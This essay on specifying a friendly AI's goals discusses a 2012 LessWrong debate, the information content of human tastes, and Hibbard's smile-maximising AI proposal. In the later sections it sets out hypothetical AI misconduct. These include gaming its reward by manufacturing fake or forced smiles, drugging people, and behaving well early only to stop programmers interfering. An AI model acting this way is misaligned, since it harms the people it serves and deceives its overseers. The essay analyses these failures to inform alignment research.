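# Must a friendly AI's goal contain human tastes, or can it let people decide?

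## The question and the 2012 exchange that posed it

Value specification is the task of stating what an artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at. Designers can write the aim down, train a system until it behaves as they want, or refer the system to people and their choices. A mistake in the aim does little harm in a program that sorts mail, but it could do great harm in a machine powerful enough to rearrange the world, because the machine would work towards whatever its goal describes, even if the description is poor. Writers on the subject used to use the term "friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals lead it to act for people's good. Most researchers now call it an "aligned AI".

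In 2012, users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argued briefly about how much a friendly AI's goal must contain. The exchange is in the comments under Dmytry's *Complexity based moral values* (2012). One commenter held that the goal must include such things as what makes food tasty and people attractive. Dmytry answered that the AI could let people decide, and was told that the AI would first have to recognise people. Nobody in the thread developed these points, but anyone who proposes a design for a friendly AI has to take a position on them.

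### Measuring a goal

The commenters pictured the AI's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state or history of the world a number, which the AI tries to make as high as it can. An online entry titled *utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns chocolate ice cream an 8, vanilla a 5 and no ice cream a 0. The agent ranks gambles by their average value. It prefers a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of nothing, worth 5.6, to a certain vanilla, but it prefers the vanilla to a coin toss between chocolate and nothing, worth 4. A friendly AI would need numbers for everything that could happen, and the commenters disagreed about how long the rule that produces those numbers has to be.

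The usual measure of length here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A program of a few dozen characters can print a million sevens, so that string has low complexity. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits. Applied to a goal, Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information remains after every regularity has been compressed away.

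Kolmogorov complexity has two limits that matter for the 2012 argument. First, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Putting an interpreter in front of a program lets it run in another language, so the shortest lengths in the two languages never differ by more than the length of the interpreter, whatever the object. This hardly matters when comparing goals that differ by millions of bits, but it does matter when they differ by a few dozen, because the choice of language alone can add or remove more than that. Second, running time doesn't count. A program that finds the best first move in chess by playing every possible game to the end fits on a page, so its answer has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though the program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

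It is also unclear which values to measure. People want things they wish they didn't want, such as the next cigarette. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the values a person would hold after going back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles, revising both until they no longer conflict. A friendly AI might serve those values and ignore passing cravings. Reflection could remove much of what people now seem to want, which would make the goal shorter than everyday behaviour suggests, or it could keep most of it. Two people who start from different intuitions may well reach different values.

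### The exchange

Dmytry's post suggests that people judge right and wrong partly by an intuitive sense of complexity. For example, happiness that comes through art seems worth having, while happiness from a wire and a battery seems banal. Dmytry makes clear in the preface that the post is not a proposal for AI. Several readers disliked the idea, and one objected that having complex values is different from valuing complexity. Another pointed to earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site, which argue against giving an AI any simple goal.

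Dmytry replied that if the laws of physics are simple, and human morality arose from them, then morality does arise from simple rules. The commenter cousin_it answered that physics can contain objects far more complex than physics itself, and asked for a strong argument that randomness had not contributed much to human morality. This is a good reply, because a few lines of code can print every possible book of a given length, but that doesn't mean each book has a short description. The description must also specify which book to stop at.

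Dmytry answered the challenge by imagining a rough simulation of evolution, run on a very powerful computer, that produces a society with acceptable morals only once in a trillion societies. He said that picking out a good one would then add just 40 bits to the description. The arithmetic is right, because 40 bits can number 2⁴⁰ different runs, or about 1.1 trillion. The whole description would therefore consist of the simulator, which Dmytry thought need not be very complex, and a 40-bit label. He added that the label could pick out any run that works.

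He also thought that one in a trillion was far too pessimistic, because so much of morality is game-theoretic, consisting of strategies that work well for agents who meet repeatedly. Elsewhere in *Complexity based moral values* he gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Over many rounds, a simple strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, does well. Dmytry argued that researchers who looked for cunning, nasty strategies found surprisingly few that worked.

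cousin_it allowed that game-theoretic principles might be simple enough. But a utility function that builds a good future for humanity probably needs other information too, "like cues for tasty food or sexual attractiveness", and cousin_it knew of no good argument why this sort of information should have low complexity.

Dmytry suspected over-fitting, the statistician's word for a model that has absorbed accidental detail. He wrote that the AI could let people decide what they want in food and looks, and that it had better do so or he would have serious regrets about it. Leaving tastes to people would save the designers the work of describing them, which was the only point the replies took up. People might also want to make these choices for their own sake, even if the AI could predict every one.

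cousin_it called the suggestion reasonable, and then pointed out that to let people decide, the AI must recognise people, "which also seems to require complexity". A third commenter, faul_sname, remarked that if recognising people were the biggest problem, then building a friendly AI would become much, much easier.

Dmytry then argued that every AI with a goal out in the world has to recognise something. The stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal fills the universe with paperclips, and even its designers would need to define a paperclip. A commenter named endoself replied that the two cases aren't symmetrical. A slightly wrong definition of a paperclip would fill the universe with staples, which is about as bad for everyone, but a slightly wrong definition of what is good for people might give a result that isn't nearly as good as the intended one. Dmytry answered that a rather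 broad definition of a person would do, and cousin_it conceded that paperclips could turn out to be pretty complex as well. The discussion then moved to other topics.

### What the forty bits leave out

Dmytry is right that if the simulator exists and produces a moral society once in a trillion runs, then the simulator and a 40-bit label are enough to describe one. But to find the label, someone has to judge which society is moral, as Dmytry's own phrase "principles we can deem moral" suggests. If people judge, the 40 bits record their verdict, and the simulation is a roundabout way of consulting them. If a program judges, it needs a test for morality, and the count should include the length of that test.

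Tastes make the gap wider. A simulated society could keep its promises and nurse its sick while enjoying food that would poison a human. Each further feature that half of the moral societies share, independently of the others, takes one more bit to specify. If one moral society in a thousand likes sweet things as we do, specifying that taste takes about ten more bits. In general, if one moral society in 2ⁿ matches human tastes, the label needs 40 + n bits. Dmytry's figure leaves out n, which is what cousin_it was asking about. Omitting n is fair only if the goal doesn't have to contain tastes, so the 40-bit argument depends on the suggestion that people decide for themselves.

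To give the AI a goal, someone would also have to derive a rule that ranks states of our world from the lives of the people in the simulated society. Nobody in the thread explained how to do this.

The commenters argued about whether any of this was practical. ArisKatsaris asked whether it would be easier to simulate a few hundred million years of evolution and extract the resulting values than to work from brain scans, biochemistry and psychology. David_Gerard wondered how anyone would extract values from brain scans either. Dmytry thought that if simple rules can produce something in principle, even by an impractical method, a practical method is much more likely to exist. That seems too hopeful as a general rule. A page of code can in principle solve chess by exhaustive search, but the best chess programs that anyone can run contain millions of learned numbers.

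Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses a nearly identical case, in which a very small program, of 100 states or so, re-runs evolutionary histories and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until it reaches one rather like humanity. (By Dmytry's method of counting, labelling that species would take about 37 bits.) The entry doesn't deny that such a program might exist, but excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard whole species of thinking beings. Its thesis that human values are complex is therefore a claim about methods that people could feasibly and acceptably use. Strict Kolmogorov complexity has no such restriction, so someone could accept both Dmytry's 40 bits and Arbital's thesis.

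### What a utility function can say about people deciding

An anonymous commenter raised a more technical objection. A utility function assigns numbers to states of the universe, so one with a term like "let people decide" must also define "people", which appears to take a lot of complexity. If Dmytry meant to score the AI's possible actions instead, the commenter called that a type error, meaning that he had used actions where the theory requires states of the universe.

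The standard theory of rational choice, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, supports this. It distinguishes acts, states and outcomes, and assigns numerical values to the outcomes. Someone chooses whether to take an umbrella (the act), it rains or it doesn't (the state), and the person ends up wet, dry and encumbered, or dry and free (the outcome). Taking the umbrella has only an expected value, calculated from the values of its possible outcomes and how likely they are.

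To put "letting people decide" into a utility function, a designer has to replace the act with a description of outcomes, such as "the people in this history chose their own dinners". The function must then sort all possible histories into those that fit the description and those that don't. These include histories full of statues, recordings, chatbots and people under hypnosis, so both "chose" and "people" need definitions.

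Still, the objection shows only that something must specify who the people are, not that this takes a long description. Nor does every machine need a utility function. A waiter robot could follow a rule about its own conduct, such as showing the guest the menu and then serving what the guest orders, without scoring any outcomes. It would still have to distinguish guests from furniture.

### Definition by reference

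Suppose a machine has to know the telephone numbers of a town's 100,000 subscribers. One way is to copy the directory into it. Seven random digits carry about 23 bits, so the numbers alone take some 2.3 million bits, and no rule will shorten them much, because a person's name doesn't predict their number. The other way is to give the machine the instruction "look it up in the directory on the hall table", which takes a few hundred bits.

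This is definition by reference. It specifies what the AI should want by saying where to find the answer ("whatever this person chooses") without stating the answer. The 2.3 million bits are still in the directory, and the short instruction works only if the machine can find the hall table, tell the directory from the cookery book beside it, and read. Unlike a copy, the instruction stays correct when the telephone company prints a new edition. But if someone swaps the directory for a false one, the machine will follow the instruction and get every number wrong, whereas a copy made earlier would be unaffected.

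In Dmytry's suggestion, people take the place of the directory. The AI's goal does not list what tastes good, because the diners know that themselves. But the AI must be able to find the diners and understand what counts as a choice they made, and nobody, including the AI, should be able to tamper with their choices.

On this reading, the two main parties in 2012 hardly contradicted each other. Arbital defines the complexity of value as a claim about an AI that must do right "without further looking at humans", so its designers have to write the complete goal. The entry says there is no simple and "non-meta" solution, and its author explains in a comment that "meta" means anything that adds a level of indirection. Letting people decide is indirection of this kind. So cousin_it could be right that a goal written out in full needs the cues for tasty food, and Dmytry could also be right that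 nobody has to write such a goal. The entry warns that the indirect route is unfinished too, with no known simple rule that would take in observations of humans and return their true values.

Later in the thread, Dmytry made a comparison that supports his case better than the simulation did. He wrote that successful legal systems rest on a few principles because citizens need to be able to predict the law quickly and easily. A constitution can be short partly because it leaves choices such as what to eat to citizens. Courts have nevertheless put a great deal of effort into deciding who counts as a person before the law.

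### Three questions inside the dispute

The commenters moved between three separate questions without marking the change.

cousin_it didn't estimate how much information human tastes contain, and only noted that there was no good argument for a low estimate. The lack of such an argument isn't evidence that the figure is high. The amount depends on how far tastes follow from a few facts about bodies and upbringing, and on whether one counts tastes as they are or as they would be in reflective equilibrium.

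Reference can replace information about human tastes in an AI's goal, but often not elsewhere in the system. A waiter can ask people what they want, but whoever decides in spring which crops to plant has to predict what people will want to eat in autumn. An AI with that job needs a detailed picture of human tastes even if its goal mentions none of them. This information is safer among the AI's beliefs than in its goal, because further evidence can correct a wrong belief, while an AI with a wrong goal has no reason to look for a correction. So for any particular system it makes sense to find out where its information about tastes comes from, and how it knows who the people are. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post, suggests another possible way to shorten the designers' work, in which people do some of the specifying by hand, without an automated process for extracting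 preferences. This assumes that values add up, and the list of things to specify has to grow if one value multiplies another.

faul_sname's remark was about whether a task that takes many bits must also be difficult, since recognising people may take a lot of information and still be easy compared with the rest of the job. The number of bits doesn't determine the difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory is easy even though it involves millions of bits, while nobody could ever find Dmytry's label, which is 40 bits long.

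Language models are the most important example of something both large and feasible, and the commenters of 2012 had nothing like them. A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. As its predictions improve, it learns a great deal about whatever people write about, including dinner and good looks. A model with ten billion adjustable numbers of sixteen bits each takes up 160 billion bits, and no one set any of them by hand. Developers then train the model on human feedback so that it produces more of the answers people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers tune the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

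Such training makes it hard to argue that there is too much information about human tastes for a machine to hold. But it does not settle what the machine will do with that information, since a model can accurately describe what a diner likes and still serve something else.

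## How much information tastes in food and looks contain

Geneticists and psychologists have collected enough good data on cousin_it's two examples, tastes in food and in looks, for a rough estimate of how much information those tastes contain.

The amount of information in tastes depends on where they come from. If tastes followed from genes that everyone has, one description would cover the whole species. If people pick up their tastes from the meals they eat and the people they know, each person needs a separate description, and someone has to keep revising it.

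### Food: receptors and experience

Babies like sweet things and grimace at bitter ones from birth. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that animals avoid being killed by poisonous berries by spitting out bitter ones.

People also inherit differences in taste and smell, and the best-known example involves coriander. *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences* describes a study in which customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe reported online whether coriander tastes soapy to them and whether they like it. One genetic variant was associated with both the soapy taste and the dislike. It lies in a cluster of eight smell-receptor genes, and the researchers considered one of them, OR6A2, a good candidate for the cause.

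*Large-scale GWAS of food liking reveals genetic determinants and genetic correlations* (May-Wilson, Matoba and colleagues, 2022) reports a genome-wide association study of liking for 139 foods and drinks, which 161,625 members of a British health study had rated from 1 to 9. Such a study compares people's DNA at a great many positions to find variants that are more common among people who score high on a trait. This one found 1,401 links between variants and likings. The links are weak. The strongest, between a smell-receptor gene and liking for onions, shifts the rating by about a third of a point, and all the common variants together explain about 8% of the differences between people in their liking for a typical food. Of the 235 links the researchers could test in other groups of people, they confirmed only 61, although 194 pointed in the same direction as before.

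Even a well-understood difference in people's taste receptors does little to predict who will eat vegetables. The gene TAS2R38 builds a receptor for certain bitter chemicals, and earlier, smaller studies had linked it to a liking for vegetables. May-Wilson and colleagues couldn't reproduce this for any vegetable, and the faint link they saw with broccoli was in the opposite direction. They did link the gene to a liking for alcoholic drinks, salty food, horseradish and grapefruit.

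Much of the rest of our taste in food comes from experience, starting before birth. Flavours from a mother's food reach the fetus through the amniotic fluid and later the baby through breast milk, and babies more readily accept flavours they have already met this way. According to the twin studies that May-Wilson and colleagues review, genes explain around half of the differences in food preferences among children, and the surroundings that siblings share explain most of the rest. Half is far more than 8%, probably in part because questionnaire answers are noisy and a scan for common variants misses rare ones. In adults, genes explain about the same share, but experiences particular to each person have replaced the shared family environment as the other influence.

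The effects of genes and experience on tastes are hard to separate. Some people carry gene variants that change how the liver breaks down alcohol, so drinking makes them feel ill. Researchers believe these people learn to dislike alcohol from feeling ill after drinking it. The genome supplies the liver enzyme, but a carrier who has never drunk alcohol would have had no chance to learn the dislike.

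### Faces: half shared, half private

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, pointed out that Cronbach's alpha can't show that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, though psychologists used to cite it as evidence that they do. Alpha estimates how well the average ratings from one group of judges would match the averages from another group of the same size. Averages become steadier as groups grow, even when individuals agree only weakly. Eighty judges whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, still produce an alpha of 0.90.

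A low correlation between two judges doesn't prove that their tastes differ, because both may be answering carelessly. Hönekopp therefore had every judge rate the same faces twice, a week apart, on a seven-point scale. He counted disagreement that appeared both times as private taste and the rest as noise.

| Judges | Faces | Correlation between two judges | Correlation of a judge with the same judge a week later | Private share of lasting taste |
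|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 white adults in Germany | 77, all white | 0.39–0.40 | 0.74 | 49–57% |
| 31 adults: 10 Asian, 11 Black, 10 white | 60, a third from each group | 0.31–0.34 | 0.72 | 56–65% |
| 100 students, half women and half men | 54, all white | 0.42–0.43 | 0.73 | 44–57% |

The lower figure in each range applies if a harsh judge merely uses the scale differently, and the higher one applies if a harsh judge really likes the faces less. Either way, private taste is about as strong as shared taste.

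The result depends on which faces people compare, because they agree more about very attractive and very unattractive faces than about the ordinary faces most people have. When Hönekopp kept only the middle half of the faces by average score, the private share rose to 84% (by the method that gives the lower figure). With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%.

Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015), in *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, asked where the private half comes from. They first developed a test with the help of more than 35,000 website visitors. Then they had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins rate 200 faces, as Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share about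 half of the genes that vary between people. If genes shape a preference, identical twins should agree more than fraternal twins do. If identical twins from the same home still disagree, the cause must be something that happened to one of them and not the other.

Medical News Today reports that two people picked at random agreed 48% and disagreed 52% in their preferences, after a correction for people's inconsistency with themselves. *Personal experiences* (Ahmed, 2015) reports that experiences unique to the individual accounted for 78% of the differences in preference, and genes for the other 22%. Germine suggested that friends, the media or the face of a first boyfriend might matter, but the study didn't measure which experiences mattered.

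Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, re-analysed the twins' ratings and included the landscapes and abstract images that the first analysis had left out. Across all three kinds of picture, the average correlation between ratings was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated pairs. Your identical twin's ratings would therefore predict what you find beautiful only a little better than a stranger's would. In a second sample of twins, genes explained 30% of the differences in face preference, so the exact contribution of genes isn't settled. Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, reached the same broad conclusion about which faces look trustworthy.

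### Predicting one person's ratings

If a model can predict a taste from a handful of examples, the taste takes little information to describe, given the model. Testing for this is a second way to look for simplicity in tastes, and the newest results are mixed.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, trained a model on ten public collections of ratings from about 20,000 people. The model learns eight numbers for each picture and estimates four for each person from 10 to 20 of that person's judgments. In one collection, about 2,500 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. The crowd's average correlated at 0.590 with a new person's ratings, and adding 20 ratings from that person raised the correlation to 0.622. For faces left out of the model's training, the correlation rose from 0.416 to 0.441.

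Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so adding the personal numbers raised that share from about 35% to 39%. This is a small gain if half of lasting taste is private. Four numbers and 20 ratings evidently miss most of what is particular to a person's taste. Higashi did find that people differ about faces in a simple way, by giving different weights to the same features. Only 1.6% of the raters in this collection had weights that, overall, ran opposite to the crowd's.

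*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) predicts people's ratings of photographs and artworks. Its method starts from the average rater and adjusts towards the individual, mainly in the ways other raters are known to differ. On photographs, the correlation was 0.640 without any ratings from the person, 0.648 after ten and 0.676 after a hundred. A model fitted only to the person's own ratings reached 0.325 after ten and 0.606 after a hundred. Tastes differ more on artworks, so the average rater was a poorer guide. There, the method's correlation was 0.421 without any ratings from the person, 0.532 after ten and 0.627 after a hundred.

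Food choices are harder to predict, or at least less studied. *UMAMI* (2026), a benchmark for dietary decisions, includes a test of how well records of what a person has eaten predict the category of food they will choose. Repeating the earlier categories was right 23% of the time, and two statistical methods were right 19% and 21% of the time, while guessing would be right 17% of the time. These methods are simple, and a better one might predict more accurately from the same records.

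Language models have done better at guessing what people like on average. In *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025), researchers showed several models pairs of recipes with similar ingredients but clearly different average ratings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, picked the better-rated recipe 64% of the time, and 85% of the time when the gap in ratings was widest. Newer models may well do better, but this test only measures how well they predict the average diner's tastes.

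People's reviews of particular dishes may reveal more about their tastes than their descriptions of themselves do. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) shows a cook's description of their own tastes (comfort food, soups, "Simple is best!") alongside reviews by a cook who loved a carrot cake with low-fat cream cheese and complained that a steak in whiskey tasted only of whiskey. Few people would think to include details like those in the reviews when describing their tastes in general.

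### Counting the bits

Suppose a designer wants to write each person's ranking of 100 dishes into an AI's goal. The dishes can be ranked in 100! ways (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1). If every order is equally likely, one person's ranking takes log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits, or 66 bytes, which is roughly a line of text. Learning the ranking through yes-or-no questions, such as "do you prefer the curry to the pie?", would take at least about 525 questions on average.

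For 8.2 billion people with unrelated rankings, the total is 4.3 trillion bits, or about 540 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. Collecting the rankings is harder, because everyone would have to answer at least 525 questions, and answer again whenever their tastes changed. The rankings also leave out a lot, such as how much better the first dish is than the second, and whether the person wants the first dish for breakfast.

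Shared taste shrinks the figure, because the designer can store the common ranking once and record only how each person departs from it. If everyone agreed completely, 525 bits would be enough for the whole world. If people agree partly, knowing the common taste saves ½ log₂(V/U) bits per dish, where V is the variance in a person's scores and U is the variance that remains once the common taste is known. This standard formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the dishes are independent of one another. There are no figures for dishes like Hönekopp's for faces, so this estimate uses the face figures. If half of the variance is shared, V/U is 2 and the saving is half a bit per dish, or at most 50 bits out of 525. The world's file would then shrink only to about 490 gigabytes. To halve it, people would have to share at least 97% of their taste.

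This saving is small because the calculation asks for exact rankings. Most of the 525 bits record distinctions such as whether a dish comes 61st or 62nd, which the diner could not repeat next week. The ratings of Hönekopp's judges correlated with their own earlier ratings at about 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the variance was noise. If ratings of dishes are similarly noisy, the formula gives one bit of lasting taste per dish, or about 100 bits per person. About 34 of those bits are common taste and the other 66 are personal. Everyone's lasting tastes in 100 dishes then come to about 68 gigabytes, an eighth of the first figure.

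Tastes also come in clusters, which the formula doesn't account for. *A Genome-Wide Association Study of Taste Liking in the Danish Population* found that people who like sour food tend to like hot food too, with a correlation of 0.43. In the British data, 34 independent components cover more than 95% of the genetic variation in liking for all the foods on the questionnaire. May-Wilson and colleagues sorted most of the foods into three broad families, which they call highly palatable (desserts, meat), low-caloric (fruit, vegetables) and acquired (unsweetened coffee, strong cheese). Liking for the first family was genetically almost unrelated to liking for the other two. Knowing that someone loves cake therefore helps little in predicting whether they like olives or salad, but it helps a good deal in predicting whether they like biscuits. A clever encoding would use these correlations to describe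 a person's tastes in fewer bits.

But there are far more than 100 dishes, which raises the total again. An exact ranking of 10,000 would take about 118,000 bits per person. The information content of human taste therefore depends on how many dishes are on the list and how finely they are ranked.

### What the genome limits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. A person's inborn tastes develop from the genome and the chemistry of the egg and the womb. The genome also specifies the rest of the body, so the share available for tastes must be far smaller.

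The inborn part of one person's tastes can therefore hold at most a seven-hundredth as much information as the 540-gigabyte file. But everyone except an identical twin has a different genome, so a file on inborn differences between people would have to draw on billions of genomes, though these overlap enormously. More importantly, learned tastes contain information that was never in the genome. A child who grows up eating kimchi gets that information from the kimchi. The genome only needs to build a brain that can learn to like what it encounters, much as a short program can store a long file that somebody types in.

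Identical twins share the same 775 megabytes of DNA and usually grow up with the same parents and meals, but they still disagree about which faces are attractive. Most of the variation in people's taste in faces comes from outside the genome. A designer who could read every gene perfectly would therefore still have to find out what each person has lived through, or ask them what they like.

### Why one standard of taste would not do

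The data give some reasons, which cousin_it didn't have in 2012, to expect tastes to be simple. People share an aversion to bitterness and a preference for symmetrical faces, their likes come in clusters, and they mostly respond to the same features of a face. One person's lasting taste in 100 dishes might fit in 100 bits, which is simple by ordinary standards. But that is still more than Dmytry's 40-bit label, and it covers only one person's taste in food and leaves out faces. cousin_it was right that the cues don't follow from game theory. Tastes contain a lot of information mainly because there are so many people, who have different experiences and keep having new ones.

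A designer might try to save space by encoding only the average taste and applying it to everyone. Hönekopp's figures allow an estimate of how often this would mispredict a person's preferences. If half of lasting taste is private, a person's taste correlates with the average at √0.5, or about 0.71. Under the bell-curve assumption, the chance that the person and the average rank two faces in the same order is ½ + arcsin(0.71)/π, or 75%. Even a perfectly measured average would therefore mispredict a typical person's preference in one comparison in four. Among faces of middling attractiveness, where 84% of lasting taste is private, it would do so in more than one in three.

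For some people, the average preference is the opposite of their own. In one of Higashi's collections of artworks, 28% of raters disagreed with the majority about whether they preferred abstract or figurative pictures. (The proportion was much smaller when different people rated the same artworks.) Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, also found personal taste particularly strong for abstract art. The average can even describe nobody: if half of diners love coriander and the other half taste soap, the average is indifference, which none of them feels.

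The average also depends on who answered. The researchers in these studies knew who the people were because they had recruited them, but recruiting also determined whose tastes counted. According to *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), the people who rated the 102 faces in Higashi's example were 62% women and on average 27 years old. May-Wilson and colleagues included only people of European descent, in a sample that was older, healthier and better educated than the British population. Their respondents gave liver a higher average score than fizzy drinks, which the researchers took as a possible sign of bias. An AI with that average in its goal would choose liver over fizzy drinks even for people with different tastes, such as children.

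Better sampling would correct the average but would not help people who are far from it. The recipe models did worse when people preferred the vegetarian dish, and Jadhav and colleagues warn that their method works least well for users unlike any earlier rater. If an AI only predicts their tastes, such people can at least correct it by sending the dish back. That would not work if the average taste were the AI's goal.

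## A one-line goal: the AI that makes people smile

An AI that aimed only at human happiness would need no list of tastes in its goal. It could learn whether a diner liked the soup by watching the diner's face. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something like this in *Super-intelligent machines* (2001). Designers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as an innate emotional value, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard described the aim as "unconditional love for all humans".

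In this design, the information about tastes stays with the people who have them. The machine uses one learned recogniser to find both those people and their smiles, so nearly everything depends on that recogniser.

Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard's AI would eventually cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognition system more accurate than any person, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. "You should not assume such a poor implementation of my idea," he wrote, meaning one that couldn't make distinctions people find trivial. Yudkowsky quotes both the proposal and the reply in *Magical Categories* (2008), and spends most of the essay on Hibbard's sentence about poor implementation.

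### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky begins with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of tanks hidden among trees and 50 photos of trees alone, then tested it on another 100 photos they had held back. It sorted every one correctly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never traced the story to a source and acknowledges that it may be false. Even if it is, success on examples from one setting doesn't guarantee success on examples from another.

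Next he counts the concepts a machine could learn. Two black-or-white pixels can form 4 images. If a concept is any way of sorting images into those that count and those that don't, 4 images allow 2⁴ = 16 concepts. Labelling two images rules out 12 of these concepts, and the remaining 4 all fit the labels but differ on the other two images. A 256-by-256 picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and the number of concepts is 2 to the power of that number. No training set could narrow them down to one, so the machine needs an inductive bias, which means it must favour some concepts over others before it sees any examples.

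Suppose the designers label some smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. As the AI becomes more capable, it encounters new things, including galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. The labels are consistent with either counting the molecular faces as smiles or excluding them. The designers would exclude them, but that information isn't in the labels.

Yudkowsky agrees with Hibbard that telling a human face from a molecular smiley is trivial. Pictures of the two contain different pixels, and any program can check whether two files are identical. But the AI also has to know which ones count as smiles, and that depends on what the classification is for. Someone cataloguing paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard would exclude molecular smileys because he doesn't want an AI to make them.

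New technology also creates cases that nobody had in mind when drawing the line. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition. Her case is just as much a problem for Dmytry's suggestion, because a machine that lets people decide has to know whether she still counts as one of them, and who may decide for her if she can't.

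Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard underestimated how complex concepts are when people adjust their boundaries without noticing, and wrongly assumed that a superintelligence would reject an option because it looked stupid to Hibbard. Yudkowsky calls the result a "magical category", a simple word that designers expect to specify everything they want the AI to do.

He then supposes that the recogniser is perfect and accepts exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". One reader added that even the early good behaviour might be a trick. A few programmers' smiles would count for almost nothing next to the number the AI could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well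 would be to stop the programmers from interfering.

In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

### What each of them got right

Hibbard was right that a capable machine could tell a person from a smiley face. Ordinary software can now do this with photographs, and an AI that could build molecular machinery could certainly distinguish its products from happy human beings. But in the 2001 design, the AI's goal comes from the simple machines. Greater intelligence would improve the AI's beliefs without making its goal any less crude than the recogniser was when it was hard-wired.

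In his reply, Hibbard replaced the simple recogniser with a superhuman one. That design is better than the one he had published, and it may well solve the problem of the smiley faces. It doesn't solve the problem of the stolen faces, which are human faces with human expressions, because the goal is still defined by the smile when it should be defined by the person smiling.

Almost all of the concepts Yudkowsky counts are gibberish that no practical learner would arrive at. His count shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that the bias will be a bad one, and recognisers trained on ordinary photographs do sort other ordinary photographs well. A powerful AI, however, would search through everything it could build for whatever scored highest per unit of resources. If the recogniser were wrong about one object in a billion, there would be about a thousand false smiles among a trillion possible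 objects, and the AI would need only one that took fewer resources than a person.

Hibbard later moved some way towards his critic. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about such dangers. He argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, and that machines should learn them statistically. To address the problem of an AI that corrupts the source of its own rewards, he proposes a utility function that evaluates the world at one time from the perspective of people at another. An AI that had to judge the world of 2060 by the values people held in 2030 would gain nothing by changing people in between so that they enjoyed whatever it served. People in 2060 may also have come to like dishes that nobody ate in 2030 without being manipulated, and the book discusses how an AI could adapt to a changing humanity.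 Hibbard calls his own design "collectivist and intrusive", and hopes that people will use such machines to look for meaning through science and avoid "a hedonistic dead end".

### Dinner as a means to a smile

Under the 2001 goal, food matters only as a way to make people happy. Suppose that a good dinner costs £10 and keeps someone smiling for an hour, while a drug costs 10p and keeps them smiling all day. A pound buys six minutes of smiling if spent on dinners and 240 hours if spent on the drug. An AI that maximised smiles would cook good dinners only until the drug existed, and it would probably invent the drug itself. After that, it would feed people whatever kept them alive most cheaply. Even if it knew everyone's tastes perfectly, it would have used that knowledge only to predict smiles.

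Someone who thinks that happiness is all that matters could accept this outcome. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three accounts of what makes a life go well. On the first, only the quality of a person's experiences counts. The second adds goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. On the third, people are well off when they get what they want. Today the three accounts mostly agree on what is good for people, such as a good dinner with friends. They conflict once a civilisation can build what the paper calls "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. Hibbard's early goal favours the first account but serves it badly, because a face can smile without anyone being happy.

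### Why people want so many things

*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why people don't treat food merely as a means to an end. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene. A very intelligent animal whose only aim was to spread its genes would eat because it had worked out that reproduction requires food, and it would give up sweets as soon as they interfered with reproduction.

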